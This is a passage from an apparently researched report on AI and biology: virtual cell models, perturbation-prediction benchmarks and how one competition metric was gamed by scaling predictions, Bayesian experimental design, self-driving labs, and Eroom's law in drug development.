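The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, runs a yearly competition for such models. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) lists the cells for which predictions would help most, including rare types, cells that won't multiply outside the body and diseased cells that biologists can't culture faithfully. Predictions are also hardest to check in those cells.

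### Building a cell from measured reactions

Mechanistic models start from the chemistry. Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first one for a whole cell in 2012. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, and divided its activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, each with its own equations. For each simulated second until the cell divides, the program calculates each process independently, then updates a shared record of the cell's contents, such as the number of copies of each protein.

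The model needed 1,900 measured quantities from more than 900 publications, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*. Simulating one division took about ten hours. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* notes that the real cell takes roughly as long. The simulation therefore saved little time per run, but researchers could run many copies at once and delete a gene without laboratory work.

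The simulated cells matched real ones on growth rate, composition and gene activity, but Karr's team had used some of those measurements to set up the model, which weakens the match as evidence. In 2013, Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues ran a better test, comparing predicted and measured growth rates for strains that each lacked one gene. Where the two disagreed, they worked out which enzymes must run at a different speed than in the model. The model helped them choose which experiments to run, but they still had to run them in the laboratory, and the results confirmed some of the corrections.

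More recent work uses JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a genome cut down to 493 genes. Even in this cell, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* lists 91 of the 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* describes a model of the cell's metabolism and compares the genes the model needs with those the living cell needs. The correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The comparison also revealed 30 genes that the cell can't live without but whose function is unclear, and a mechanistic model can't include what they do until someone discovers it.

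Karr's model used about 3.6 measured quantities per gene. At that rate, a model of a human cell with 20,000 genes would need about 72,000, and many of them would differ between a neuron and a liver cell. AI could collect the published values far faster than Karr's team did, but many of the values needed have never been measured.

### Learning from perturbed cells

Learned models predict a cell's response to an intervention without simulating the reactions in between. Their training data come mostly from Perturb-seq, in which biologists use CRISPR to turn one gene up or down in each of many thousands of cells. Some days later they break the cells open and count the RNA from every gene, which shows how active each gene was. This destroys the cells, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after, and instead compare the altered cells with unaltered ones from the same culture. A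 neural network then learns to predict the difference.

Researchers first train the largest of these networks, called foundation models, on RNA counts from millions of ordinary cells, hoping the models will learn how genes depend on one another. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. One test used leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

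The rival method was simple addition (on a logarithmic scale):

predicted response to A and B = response to A + response to B

If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, this rule multiplies the two effects and predicts a sixfold rise when both are turned up. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the rule. In a second test, on altering single genes whose alteration was absent from the models' training data, no model was consistently more accurate than assuming that every gene has the average effect.

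In the second test, a plain linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line performed best. Data on altered cells helped much more than data on millions of unaltered ones. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and newer models have appeared since. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline performed best.

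Some of the disagreement since then is about what to measure. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and three simple baselines on predicting how blood cells from new donors would respond to an immune signal. All nine made predictions that had correlations above 0.9 with the real response, yet they correctly named only about 18 of the 50 genes that changed most. A biologist looking for a drug target usually cares about those 50 genes, so the high correlation would not help much.

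### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute's first competition, in 2025, used new measurements of about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, with 300 genes turned down one at a time. Teams received some of the results and predicted the rest. More than 300 teams made final submissions. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on every metric. The winners, from BioMap Research, added simple statistics to their neural network because pure AI did not reliably do better.

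There were three metrics. One was the average error across all genes, on which almost every model did worse than the baseline. The scoring did not penalise this, so the leading teams ignored it. Another measured how well a model picked out the genes that changed. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, caused the most trouble:

score = 1 − (rank − 1)/N

To find the rank, the organisers sorted the real effects of all N interventions by how close they were to a prediction. If the right intervention is third closest out of 100, the score is 0.98.

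Distance here meant the sum of the absolute differences over all genes, so teams could raise their scores by making their predictions far too large. If a team multiplies its predictions by a very large number λ, then for a gene with predicted change p and real change t, the difference |λp − t| becomes λ|p| − t if p is positive and λ|p| + t if p is negative. Because λ|p| is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on whether the model got the direction of each change right, with bigger real changes counting for more. Team Outlier, which came third, analysed this effect in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025). *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that random data put through similar transformations sometimes outscored the top models.

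Arc replied that scaling alone was not enough to win, because teams still had to identify the right genes. But it added a prize for all-round performance on seven metrics, and in 2026 it ranked every team on a combination of six metrics.

The 2026 task was also harder. Teams had to predict the effect of turning down 300 genes in three cell lines for which they had only measurements of untouched cells. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the results, which Arc announced in November:

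| Place | Team | Score | Main source of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of altered cells |
| 2 | FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets |
| 3 | Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | Its own and outside data, more than 37 million cells |

The next four teams were all within 0.012 of third place. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, probably owed much of its lead to data that the others didn't have, though its statistical methods also differed. FlowState's result supports the opposite side of the argument. Its two members had no laboratory and no foundation model, but they carefully reconciled results from 128 studies that used different methods and gene names. AI could presumably do that kind of work on a much larger scale.

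For almost all of the 300 genes, public data already showed what happens in other cell lines when biologists turn the gene down. The leading teams started from those results and adjusted them, so they were not predicting the effect of an untested intervention in an untested cell type. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

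Arc's own analysis supports him. In the validation round, different cell types' responses to turning down the same gene had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten best models predicted 0.77 to 0.89. The models had mostly learned what cells have in common. They also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically caused 22 to 44 detectable changes in that round, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. Some of the extra changes may be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

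Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* describes a model trained on more than 564 million cell states to predict how a cell's response differs from the average one, and claims that it captures nearly 50% more "true biological signal" than a simple average does. The company and its academic partners also used the model to find drugs that, in the laboratory, made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy. This is useful, but a few successful candidates don't show how often the model is wrong.

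### Counting the combinations

Most diseases involve many genes, and many drugs affect several proteins at once, so studying genes one at a time is not enough. The 20,000 human genes form about 200 million possible pairs and about 1.3 trillion possible triples.

The largest project to collect such data gives a sense of scale. Illumina (2026) plans to measure a billion cells from more than 200 cell lines, with every gene altered in turn, and then to reach five billion cells within three years. A billion cells spread over 200 lines and 20,000 genes leaves 250 cells for each combination. By July 2026, Illumina had sequenced more than 350 million. If it kept to 250 cells per combination and five billion cells every three years, covering a single cell type would take this long:

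| Genes altered together | Combinations | Cells needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20,000 | 5 million | about a day |
| 2 | 200 million | 50 billion | 30 years |
| 3 | 1.3 trillion | 330 trillion | 200,000 years |

Testing five strengths of intervention at five time points would multiply every row by 25. The human body also has hundreds of cell types. A hundredfold increase in throughput could make pairs manageable, but triples would still take 2,000 years for one cell type.

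Better measurements may improve cell models more than data from additional cells would. In a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, Cellular Intelligence, a company that models cell signalling, reported that measurement quality limits performance separately from the amount of data. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell.

### Whether most combinations can be skipped

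Nobody proposes to measure every triple. Genes work in groups, so the effect of a combination may often be predictable from the effects of its parts. If it always were, 20,000 single-gene experiments, one for each gene, would be enough to predict the effects of all 200 million pairs. The number of further experiments needed depends on how often this prediction fails.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs, or 124,000 responses, and found that 5,035 of them (4%) differed clearly from simple addition. Part of the agreement in the rest is trivial, because a gene that responds to neither A nor B will usually not respond to both together. The 4% also amounts to about 41 genes per pair that addition gets wrong, any of which might matter to a patient.

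Yeast provides much broader evidence. In 2016, Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported making about 23 million strains, each with two altered genes. In roughly 900,000 of the pairs, also about 4%, the effect on growth differed from what the single alterations would predict. Genes that do similar jobs tended to interact with the same partners, which makes many of these interactions predictable.

In 2018 Elena Kuzmin and colleagues tested about 200,000 three-gene combinations in yeast and estimated that the whole genome contains about 100 times as many unexpected three-way interactions as two-way ones. Yeast has about 2,000 times as many gene triples as pairs, so a given triple is about 20 times less likely to produce a new interaction. But with about 900,000 two-way interactions, the estimate still implies about 90 million three-way interactions in a single-celled organism with 6,000 genes,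 and these experiments measured only growth.

So biology has a great deal of structure, and a virtual cell would need far fewer experiments than the table above implies, though how many fewer is unknown for human cells. Results from the 2026 competition suggest that the structure within a cell type is easier to learn than the differences between cell types. If so, sampling more cell types may help more than measuring more combinations in the same few cancer cell lines.

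### Organs, immunity and whole bodies

A cell in a dish has a steady supply of nutrients and is surrounded by copies of itself. In the body, it receives hormones and signals from neighbouring cells, and a drug reaches it only after the gut, blood and liver have processed it. A model of a patient has to predict every stage correctly. If it predicted each of five stages correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would predict the whole chain correctly only 33% of the time.

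The immune system is particularly hard to predict. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to calm the immune system. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times larger, but all six men suffered organ failure within a day. They all survived. Researchers later found that in these monkeys, one type of immune cell lacks the protein that the antibody binds to. A virtual cell that correctly described the human version might have revealed the danger, but it would also have needed to predict how the activated cells would activate others throughout the body.

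Some simulations of organs already work well. Elisa Passini and colleagues (2017) used a model of human heart muscle cells to predict which of 62 drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, and were right for 89% of them. Regulators have accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of some animal tests since 2008. Both succeed because researchers know which few quantities matter, such as the currents through a handful of ion channels in the heart cell, or glucose and insulin in the blood. Nobody has found a similarly small set of quantities for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

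Whole animals are even harder to simulate than single cells. Biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still can't simulate everything the worm does. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are or how they change with experience.

### Forecasts and a fair test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, maybe within a decade or so. That would presumably require something close to a virtual patient. The drug chemist Derek Lowe was sceptical on his blog the same month, because much of the underlying biology is still unknown. In August 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues wrote that predicting the results of experiments nobody has done was an elusive goal. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, is less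 negative, and says "the jury is still out" on foundation models because they do better on some newer metrics. Arc itself wrote in 2026 that it would be pleasantly surprised if any model could reliably replace Perturb-seq that year.

A fair test would ask for predictions before anyone runs the experiment, about genes or drugs for which no cell type has data. The result could then go on a scale with two fixed points:

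gap closed = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − repeat error)

The baseline error is the error of the best simple guess, and the repeat error is the difference between the results of two laboratories that run the same experiment. A score of 0 means the model is no better than the simple guess, and a score of 1 means it is as good as repeating the experiment. Burke's remark suggests that today's models would score close to 0 if the baseline were a measurement from another cell line.

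Even a score of 1 on RNA might not be enough. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that took part in the 2025 competition, argues that RNA is only a fingerprint of the cell's state and that developers should test models on the decisions people want to make with them. For example, a model might choose 20 drugs for a tumour type absent from its training data, and a laboratory would test them alongside 20 chosen by experts. That would take weeks or months. A virtual patient could be tested on predicting which drugs now entering trials will harm or help people, but the results would take years.

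## Choosing experiments so that fewer are needed

A model that is too inaccurate to replace an experiment can still help a researcher decide which experiment to run, as Karr's simulated bacterium did. Good choices reduce the number of experiments a project needs, which matters more as thinking gets faster and experiments take up more of the total time.

### Expected information gain

Statisticians can score a planned experiment by its expected information gain, which is how much uncertainty it should remove on average. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. In words:

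expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. It is one bit when there are two equally likely hypotheses and zero when one hypothesis is certain.

McCarty's researcher, who found no plant protein in her bacteria, thinks there is a 1/3 probability that they made the protein and broke it down, and a 2/3 probability that they never read the gene. That is 0.92 bits of uncertainty. With the error rates from the earlier example, her RNA test has a one in three chance of detecting RNA. If it does, the probability of breakdown rises to 90% and 0.47 bits remain. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 5% and 0.29 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.35 bits, so the test's expected gain is 0.57 bits. Repeating the protein test would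 gain nothing, because both explanations predict the same result.

Bayesian experimental design repeats this calculation after each experiment. The researcher assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and works out what results each one predicts. She then scores every experiment she could run, runs the best one, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule before scoring the experiments again. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) say in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that choosing step by step usually works better than fixing all the experiments at the start, because each choice can use the earlier results. But it takes more rounds of experiments, run one after another.

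The scores can be very hard to compute because a program has to simulate many possible results of each experiment and calculate what the researcher would believe after each one. Rainforth and colleagues call this a major reason few scientists have used the method. More computing power would directly help.

### Active learning and Bayesian optimization

In active learning, a machine-learning model picks the experiments that should improve its predictions most, often those whose results it predicts with the least certainty. Bayesian optimization has the narrower goal of finding the best recipe, which doesn't necessarily require accurate predictions for the bad ones. It is the most widely used way of choosing experiments in autonomous laboratories, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025).

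Bayesian optimization starts by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested recipe, the model gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty. A common rule then picks the recipe with the highest score:

score = prediction + 2 × uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60% for one reaction, give or take 5 percentage points, and 50% for another, give or take 15. Adding twice the margin to each prediction gives scores of 70 and 80, so the algorithm tries the second reaction. Its predicted yield is lower, but the prediction is less certain, so the actual yield could be much higher than predicted.

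Laboratories often run experiments in batches, and the 64 highest scores may belong to 64 nearly identical recipes. Ideally, the software would choose the whole batch to maximize the combined information from its results, as *CO-BED* (2023) describes. There are usually far too many possible batches for that, so most software takes shortcuts. One shortcut is to add experiments one at a time, allowing for those already in the batch. Another, called Thompson sampling, draws a different plausible version of the truth from the model for each place in the batch and picks the best recipe in each version. Either way, the result of one experiment can't guide the choice of others in the same batch, so bigger batches usually mean fewer rounds but more experiments.

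### Three small cases

Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 compounds kills a bacterium, and a lab can test any mixture of them without error. The lab numbers the compounds from zero in binary, which takes 20 digits. One test mixes all the compounds whose first digit is 1, the next mixes all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The 20 results, with 1 for a kill and 0 for no kill, are the binary digits of the effective compound's number.

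If all the compounds are equally likely, finding the right one takes 20 bits of information, and a yes-or-no test provides at most one bit, so no reasoner could guarantee an answer in fewer than 20 tests. The mixtures don't depend on earlier results, so the laboratory can run all 20 tests in a single round. In practice, though, half a million compounds in one dish would probably dilute one another or react with one another.

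If the laboratory has to test the compounds one by one, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, it will test about half of them on average, or roughly 524,000. The first test has an expected information gain of only 0.00002 bits because the result will almost certainly be negative. A superintelligence would do no better here than someone choosing compounds at random. Robots could test many compounds at once, but the number of tests would be the same. If prior knowledge of chemistry narrows the candidates to 1,000, however, the average falls to about 500.

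Random noise imposes a different limit. To compare two groups, a researcher needs roughly this many measurements in each:

measurements per group = 16 × (noise / effect size)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups by the usual statistical standard, a researcher needs about 16 times the square of the ratio of noise to effect size in measurements per group. Suppose a gene changes the growth rate of bacteria by 2%, and growth rates vary by 10% between identical cultures. She needs 400 cultures per group, or 1,600 if the effect is only 1%. Clinical trials are large for the same reason. A cleverer researcher would need just as many measurements to average away the same random noise, but she might notice that uneven temperatures in the incubator cause much of the variation. If correcting for them halves the noise, 100 cultures per group are enough to detect the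 2% effect.

Better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed by finding more informative tests, supplying prior knowledge and making measurements less noisy. Once a laboratory has done all it can in these ways, more thought about the same question won't reduce the number further.

### Adam and Eve

Ross King and colleagues in Britain were among the first to let a machine run the whole research loop. Their robot scientist, Adam, searched for the unidentified genes behind enzymes that biologists knew yeast must have. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that the software chose experiments to minimize the total cost of finding the genes. In 2004, King's team reported that this approach cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random.

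*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam later tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. When the team searched the literature more thoroughly, it found published evidence for six of the 12, so a better search beforehand might have saved some of the work. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but each typically ran for four days.

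Its successor, Eve, looked for drugs against tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve tests a random part of a library of compounds, learns which chemical structures tend to work, and then picks batches of 64 compounds whose predicted activity is high or highly uncertain. In the paper's economic model, this was cheaper than standard screening. But Eve's best-known discovery, that a cancer drug candidate called TNP-470 blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite, came from ordinary screening of about 1,600 approved and experimental drugs, without this selection method.

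### How many experiments algorithms save

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 63 comparisons from 42 studies of autonomous laboratories. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the algorithm

Both methods have to reach the same result. The median was 6, and the values ranged from 1.3 to 100. These examples show how much the task and the reference method matter:

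| Task | Variables | Reference method | Acceleration factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best temperature for making a material | 1 | Human experts | 1.3 |
| Solubility of a drug | 6 | Random choice | 5 |
| Toughness of a printed structure | 4 | Same algorithm without simulation results | 10 |
| Toughness of a printed structure | 4 | Even grid of designs | 18 or 56 |
| Metal film with two desired properties | 4 | Random choice | 100 |

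The figures of 18 and 56 come from the same research, with different toughness targets. In the row above, prior knowledge from a computer simulation cut the number of physical tests the algorithm needed by a factor of ten.

The median probably overstates what most laboratories would gain. The most common comparison was with random choice, but few scientists choose experiments at random, and developers of a new algorithm are more likely to publish a large saving than a small one. In one comparison with 50 expert chemists, the chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, when their knowledge helped most because the algorithm had little data. The algorithm overtook them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

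Simulations by Adesiji and colleagues agree with the worked cases. The algorithm needed more experiments when good recipes occupied a narrower part of the range, and noise made the hardest searches much longer.

An acceleration factor also measures savings in experiments rather than in days. Suppose each experiment takes a day, and an algorithm needs 100 experiments run one after another, while random choice needs 600. A laboratory that can run 600 at once would finish in a day by choosing at random, but would take 100 days with the algorithm. Careful selection saves the most time when equipment is scarce, and it has to work well when experiments are run in large batches if progress is to be fast.

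### Language models as planners

A language model might combine a chemist's background knowledge with an algorithm's systematic search, but the evidence so far is mixed. MacKnight and Regio (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, found that language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on five sets of reactions with a single goal, especially when good solutions were rare. Bayesian optimization did better on a sixth set, which had more than one goal. They recommend it for problems with several goals and for unfamiliar chemistry, where a language model has less knowledge to draw on. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, reached a much more negative conclusion. The language models they tested did no worse when the experimental results were randomly shuffled,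 which suggests that the models were not learning from the results.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five language models chose experiments in seven problems, using published measurements in place of new experiments. No version clearly beat the average statistical algorithm across all seven problems. Knowing the chemistry was worth about one batch of experiments, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so the benefit may be zero.

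The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, yet kept choosing recipes close to those they had already seen. Akke and colleagues think this could explain the finding by Gupta's team, because shuffling the results leaves the list of tested recipes unchanged. When Akke's team hid the list and let a model learn only through a statistical tool, the model explored more, but its results did not reliably improve. The team used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may explore better.

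Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on real experiments in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*. A robot mixed food colouring and water to match a target mixture's light absorption. Claude matched three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization took 21 and 34 mixtures for the first two and had not matched the third after 48.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each method had only one attempt at each target. Part of Claude's lead came from better starting samples. It began with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids, while the other algorithm began with 12 random mixtures. Without the starting samples, the counts are 5 for Claude and 9 for the other algorithm on the first target, and 18 and 22 on the second.

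Claude took about 19 seconds to choose each mixture, and the robot took about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. Choosing instantly would have reduced the total time by only 7%, whereas needing 10 mixtures instead of 21 roughly halved it.

Language models may be more useful for noticing that an experiment is set up wrong. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that supervises Bayesian optimization. While adjusting how water-repellent a surface was, the agent caught and corrected a measurement failure. It then concluded that the target was probably out of reach with the available chemicals and recommended changing them, whereas an ordinary algorithm would have kept searching.

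### A million years of thought per experiment

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spending millions of years' worth of research on choosing experiments. This makes economic sense if thinking is cheap enough. How much it would help depends on how far today's experiments fall short of the best possible ones.

If better choices made each experiment as useful as six of today's, the effect would be like having six times as much equipment. With σ at 0.5, the earlier ceiling on the rate of progress would rise from 2.5 to about 9.5 times today's rate, close to the tenfold rate needed for a century of progress in a decade. But the sixfold saving is mostly relative to choosing experiments at random, and scientists already choose better than that. σ may also already include some of the gain, since it measures how well thought can replace experiments.

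However, the benchmarks probably miss the biggest savings. In them, an algorithm chooses from a fixed list of experiments and can't invent a new kind of test, which is what reduced half a million tests to 20 in the worked case. With a vast amount of thought, AI could find such tests in fields where nobody has looked hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is therefore plausible for questions with many untried ways of measuring the answer, but much weaker where researchers already have a good test whose results are slow or noisy.

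### When the model behind the choices is wrong

Every score for an experiment depends on a model of what might be true. If the model leaves out the right explanation, that explanation has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. An experiment that would reveal the omission also doesn't score higher for doing so. Efficient selection can then make matters worse by using the whole budget to distinguish between wrong explanations.

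Adam made a mistake of this kind. It predicted that the yeast gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, tested yeast without the gene on 11 nutrients chosen for that hypothesis, and confirmed the prediction. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase, which helps to regulate metabolism and could have caused the same changes in growth. Adam could not have considered this explanation because its model of yeast did not include kinases. Sparkes and colleagues note that the gene might do both jobs. Biologists had already identified the kinase, so a system with access to more of the literature could have avoided the error, though the literature would not help with a mechanism that nobody has discovered.

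Language models can also overlook good options. Akke and colleagues found that, for one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst), even with a statistical tool to guide them. Asking several models may not help because, as DeBardeleben points out, they can share training data and make the same errors. He recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could disprove the assumptions behind their other work.

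Some algorithms do this crudely by choosing one experiment in 20 at random, which can reveal a good recipe in a region where the model predicted poor results. Random choices would not have helped Adam much, since the missing kinase could affect growth on many nutrients. A biochemist could instead purify the protein and check whether it carries out the reaction.

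## Running many experiments at once in automated laboratories

Careful selection reduces the number of experiments a project needs, and automation lets a laboratory run more of them at once. Robots can fill thousands of tiny wells with different mixtures, work through the night and record every result. The laboratory completes more experiments in a given time, but each one still takes as long as before.

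### When a wide batch can replace later rounds

A project that needs ten serial rounds of two weeks each takes 20 weeks whether the laboratory has ten robots or ten thousand. Extra robots shorten the project only if researchers can merge rounds by running in advance every experiment that a later round might require.

This quickly becomes expensive. Imagine a recipe that involves ten decisions with four options each, where the best option depends on the choices already made:

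| Decisions settled per round | Experiments per round | Total experiments | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 20 weeks |
| 2 | 16 | 80 | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4 weeks |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1 million | 2 weeks |

Halving the time from 20 weeks to 10 takes twice as many experiments, but halving it from four weeks to two takes 512 times as many. If the decisions didn't affect one another, the laboratory could test all 40 options in one round. A large first batch therefore works best when the parts of a problem are nearly independent, or when the laboratory needs to merge only a few rounds.

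Researchers also have to be able to list the later experiments in advance. A lab can't test improvements to an enzyme that nobody has discovered yet, however many robots it has. An AI that reasons better than people might foresee options that people would think of only after seeing the earlier results, and so combine rounds that people would have to run one after another. There may be many rounds to combine. R&D World reports that one project in synthetic biology, which redesigns organisms, can take hundreds of cycles of designing, building and testing.

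### Cheaper screening and more expensive drugs

For decades, drug companies have relied on high-throughput screening, in which robots test large libraries of molecules to find the few that act on a chosen protein. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist produced per year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a library against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

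Meanwhile, new drugs became far more expensive to develop. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, falling roughly 100-fold in total. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

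The number of approvals held steady at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending grew, so the trend may well have been worse without screening. But the huge gains in screening throughput clearly did not produce similar gains in approvals. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that fail, many of them in human trials, and cheaper screening reduces that cost only if it picks better candidates.

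### Why a better test can beat a faster one

Scannell and Bosley built a model of this choice. Each candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. A test with a validity of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 is useless. In the model, a company tests many candidates and continues developing those with the highest scores.

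Suppose 1 in 100 candidates would succeed in patients. The chance that a chosen candidate succeeds then follows from the model's equations:

| Correlation with patient outcome | Choosing the top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 35% | 52% |

A company that picks the top 1 in 1,000 candidates using a test with a correlation of 0.5 is right 23% of the time. If it switches to a cheaper test with a correlation of 0.4 and screens ten times as many candidates, it is right only 21% of the time. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or impossible to measure, yet in some cases it can offset a 100-fold change in throughput. Extra throughput achieves little when the test is very poor. At a correlation of 0.2,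 screening 100 times as many candidates raises the success rate from 3% to 6%.

Adding more tests does not reliably improve decisions. A second test can make them worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but poorly with what happens in patients.

The model shows that declining validity could explain Eroom's law, but not that it does, because companies rarely know these correlations. Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests become redundant once they have led to effective drugs. For example, tests in animals with bacterial infections predicted well which antibiotics would work in people. Companies used them to find effective drugs, and once the patents expired there was little money in finding more. Researchers were left with diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the laboratory tests are poor.

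### Other explanations, and the case of DNA sequencing

Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives most weight to the growing stock of cheap generic drugs. Generics rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. A new drug has to improve on them to be worth its price, which pushes companies towards diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. Standards for experimenting on patients have also changed since the 1950s and 1960s, when doctors used methods that may have been very productive but would horrify people today.

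Another common explanation is that companies found the easiest drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this is circular unless someone can say what makes a drug easy to find, other than that people found it early. These explanations could all be true, and nobody has worked out how much of the decline each accounts for.

The decline stopped around 2010, and yearly approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell attributes part of this recovery to genetics, which made better laboratory tests possible for some rare diseases with simple genetic causes. That supports the case for predictive validity, although the newer drugs also tend to have fewer eligible patients.

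DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, largely because machines now read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel and computers piece them together. A run on a large machine still takes a day or two, so most of the gain came from reading more DNA in each run. This helped biologists because they wanted the sequence itself, which is what the machines measure. But cheap sequencing, like other advances, did not stop the decline in the productivity of drug research, because a gene's sequence is a much weaker guide to whether a drug will help a patient.

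Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug R&D productivity in the near term, partly because it would learn from the same unreliable tests. His argument applies less to AI that could invent better tests, and such tests would help more than almost any increase in the number of robots.

### A-Lab and the problem of reading results

Autonomous laboratories combine this kind of throughput with software that chooses the next experiment. At A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. Software then identifies the products and, if necessary, selects another recipe for the robots to try.

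In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had attempted 58 compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them, which they described as new. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the published X-ray data and concluded that none was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds, which the software had apparently misidentified as the perfectly ordered crystals A-Lab was meant to make.

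*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that *Nature* later published a correction. The robots had evidently made dozens of materials quickly, which is useful in itself. But the laboratory was much less reliable at interpreting the results, and a system that misinterprets one experiment can choose the next one badly. More careful analysis of the X-ray data exposed the problem without new experiments, so a better reasoner might have avoided it.

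Claims about the speed of such laboratories vary widely. According to Sisson, A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago also runs autonomous laboratories, but AZoM reported that the whole system was "not yet" faster than a human scientist. Much of the difference may come from whether people count the experiments completed or the time each one takes. A robot working day and night has about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, and handling many samples at once multiplies its output further.

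### Six rounds in six months

The largest published test of a language model running such a laboratory comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using GPT-5 to try to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The paper had not been peer reviewed as of June 2026.

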